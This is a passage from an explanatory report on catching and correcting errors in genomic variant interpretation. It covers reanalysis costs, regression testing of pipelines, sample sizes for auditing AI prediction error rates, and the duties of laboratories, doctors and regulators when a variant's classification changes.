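Computing is now a trivial part of the cost, and expert time costs far more. Annotating 1,000 genomes for Talos cost about $11, and over 29 monthly rounds Talos gave analysts an average of one new variant to review per 200 cases. Solve-RD's reviewers spent an average of 42.8 minutes per patient, or about eight and a half hours per family diagnosed. In Boston, the two rounds of review and the internal reports took roughly 43 hours, or 1.3 hours per probable cause found, not counting the doctors' time or the work of building the system.

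Most of this work is designed to find missed diagnoses. Solve-RD and Talos took undiagnosed patients, and the Boston search left out people whose reports already listed a variant, so none of the three would detect a wrong diagnosis. Yet of the 440 reanalyses that Boston's doctors requested, 12 led the laboratory to downgrade or remove a variant. Sentell and Zawati (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, cite a study of an inherited heart disease in which 10% of patients lost their diagnosis after a variant was downgraded. A laboratory that wants to find such errors has to reanalyse its positive results too.

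### Rerunning the same samples after every change

A laboratory can also keep a fixed set of samples and rerun them whenever a program, model, database or reference genome changes. The set might combine Genome in a Bottle samples with samples from patients whose diagnoses are certain. Rerunning stored reads tests only the software, so the laboratory has to sequence the reference DNA again to test the chemistry and the machines as well.

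F1 alone is a poor way to compare the old and new versions. An update that fixes 5,000 errors and makes 5,000 new ones leaves the score about the same, so the laboratory should compare the two lists of variants line by line.

Differences between a laboratory's old and new results for the same sample can reveal old errors. Suppose a laboratory switches to the masked version of GRCh38 and finds new variants in the CBS gene of the benchmark sample HG002. The old pipeline probably missed CBS variants in patients too. If the laboratory recorded which reference genome it used for each patient, it can identify those analyzed with the old version and reanalyze only CBS, starting with patients whose symptoms fit a CBS disorder.

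McDevitt and colleagues require laboratories to keep checking their methods and take part in external quality assessment, in which an outside body tests many laboratories in the same way. But testing with a fixed set of samples reveals only the faults that those samples trigger.

### How many predictions to audit

To estimate how often a model is wrong overall, a laboratory can draw predictions at random and test them by an independent method. If a share *p* of all predictions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain no error is

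(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean audit one time in 20. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer for a large sample is close to

*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 randomly chosen predictions contain no error, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The limit is the same whether the model has made 10,000 predictions or 9 billion, the number in the AlphaGenome Atlas, but the number of errors it allows is not:

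| Predictions tested, none wrong | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows among 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 90 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 900,000 |

A single error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Noise in the laboratory test can also make correct predictions look wrong. If this happens to 2% of them, 300 correct predictions will produce about six apparent errors. The auditors also have to decide beforehand what counts as an error, for example a measured change in gene activity of more than 20% where the model predicted none.

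Testing only the top-ranked predictions, which are the ones people act on, doesn't estimate the overall error rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of predictions in the top 0.1% of the Atlas are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.5%, or about 0.52%. A laboratory that tested only the top group would estimate 20% and miss the 45 million errors further down, including every harmful variant that the model had scored as harmless. With another model, the estimate could be too low, if the highest scores went to the easiest cases.

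A purely random sample has the opposite weakness. Of 300 variants drawn from the whole Atlas, most likely none would be in the top 0.1%, so an audit that found no errors would provide no evidence about the scores that matter most to a doctor. The usual solution is to draw a separate random sample from each range of scores, report each error rate, and average the rates, weighted by the number of variants in each range, to get the overall error rate.

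### Who has to look again, and who has to tell whom

Reclassifying a variant often takes years, and guidelines are vague about who should keep checking. McDevitt and colleagues say that a laboratory must consider a review after a period it chooses, such as 12 months, but only if something prompts it. The prompt can be another patient with the same variant, newly published evidence, new symptoms in the family, or a doctor's request. *Genetic testing and counseling for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (Miller, Brown and colleagues, 2024) is a practice resource for American genetic counsellors on an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. It reports that nobody has formally set an interval for reviews, though the general suggestion is every one to three years, and it advises rechecking any classification made before the 2015 guidelines.

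The professional bodies divide the duties differently. The last three rows follow Sentell and Zawati's summary:

| Body | Looking for new evidence | After a label changes |
|---|---|---|
| European Molecular Genetics Quality Network | Laboratory considers a review when prompted | Laboratory should notify doctors and other laboratories if care is likely to change, and must decide whether to reissue the report |
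| American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics | Laboratory sets its own policy and answers requests | Laboratory informs the doctor, who makes reasonable efforts to reach the patient |
| Canadian College of Medical Geneticists | Doctor asks; laboratory has no duty to search | Laboratory reports significant changes; doctor tries to reach the patient |
| European Society of Human Genetics | Laboratory has no duty to reanalyse systematically | Laboratory must update reports and contact the doctors of patients who may be affected |

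None of the four requires the laboratory to search its archive routinely. In one survey that Sentell and Zawati cite, 59% of clinicians thought laboratories should start the process, but only 39% of laboratory directors agreed.

The law does not settle the question either. Sentell and Zawati found no statute that requires routine reinterpretation and no court that had held anyone liable for failing to do it. In the American case *Williams v. Quest/Athena*, a child died, and the child's genetic variant was later reclassified as pathogenic. The plaintiff argued that the correct classification would have led to different treatment, but the court found too little evidence that the original classification had caused the death.

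Regulators deal mainly with errors that somebody has already found. American rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, require a laboratory that discovers an error in a reported result to tell whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep both versions. A label that was reasonable when the laboratory assigned it arguably isn't an error under these rules. In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to apply its medical device rules to tests that laboratories develop themselves, but a federal court struck that down in March 2025. The FDA does regulate companies that sell AI software as a medical device, and they can agree with it in advance which updates they may make to a model and which tests each update must pass. In the European Union, hospitals that make their own diagnostic tests must review their experience of using them and correct problems. The EU's AI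 Act will also require high-risk systems to log their operation, but for diagnostic products that need outside certification, this was not due to apply before August 2027.

### Where corrections get stuck

A correct label can be public for years without clinics using it. In *Unrecognised actionability for breast cancer risk variants identified in a national-level review*, Fortuno, Cops and colleagues (2024) collected 944 different variants that 11 Australian cancer genetics centres still listed as uncertain. An expert panel had already classified 186 of them (20%) in ClinVar, 175 as benign or likely benign and 11 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Another 45 had matching labels from several laboratories. When the team applied current gene-specific rules to the remaining 713, it could move 546 towards benign and 20 towards pathogenic.

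The team then asked the laboratories and the centres what happens when a label changes. All six laboratories said that they routinely tell the centres about upgrades, but only four of the nine people who answered for the centres said that their laboratory does. Both accounts could be true, because only two of the six laboratories regularly reviewed uncertain variants, and the others may not have noticed every change. Three laboratories said that they couldn't trace earlier patients with a variant that they had left out of the report.

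Even a laboratory that finds the right patient may not be able to deliver the news. In the Boston search, 42 patients had a variant worth sending to a doctor. Staff turnover meant the hospital had to find a new doctor for 24 of them. The hospital had lost contact with five patients, and two had died. By the time of publication, one patient had received a report of a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, and five had received reports of promising but uncertain ones. In the survey *Attitudes toward uncertain results from prenatal exome sequencing*, only 21.4% of professionals would contact patients again about a variant reclassified many years after the test. Patients may welcome the news more than doctors expect. Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, interviewed 20 people with a reclassified variant. Many took the news as a sign of continuing care, though they wanted it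 explained better.

Software picks up corrections to a database such as ClinVar only if it checks the database again. Talos checks ClinVar on every run, and an average of 32 days passed between new evidence becoming public and a patient's diagnosis. A model trained on an old ClinVar release keeps any errors it learned from wrong labels until someone retrains it, and users then also have to replace their stored scores.

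Old mistakes can also enter a model designed to find them. Rockowitz and colleagues trained their search network using 2,575 reported variants as positive examples and, as negative examples, 53,223 variants that had passed the filters but weren't reported. Any disease-causing variant the laboratory had overlooked would have been a negative example, and validation against the same reports couldn't reveal the mistake.

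Retraction notices formally correct the record, but many readers miss them. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted article after its retraction, and reported in 2021 that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing papers were probably already in press when the notice appeared, but that doesn't excuse citations made years later. Software can now check a reference list against the Retraction Watch database, which has been free to use since 2023. This catches a direct citation of the 2020 cancer microbe paper, but misses a study that cites only a later paper built on the same data, unless its authors have retracted that paper too, as Hermida and colleagues did.
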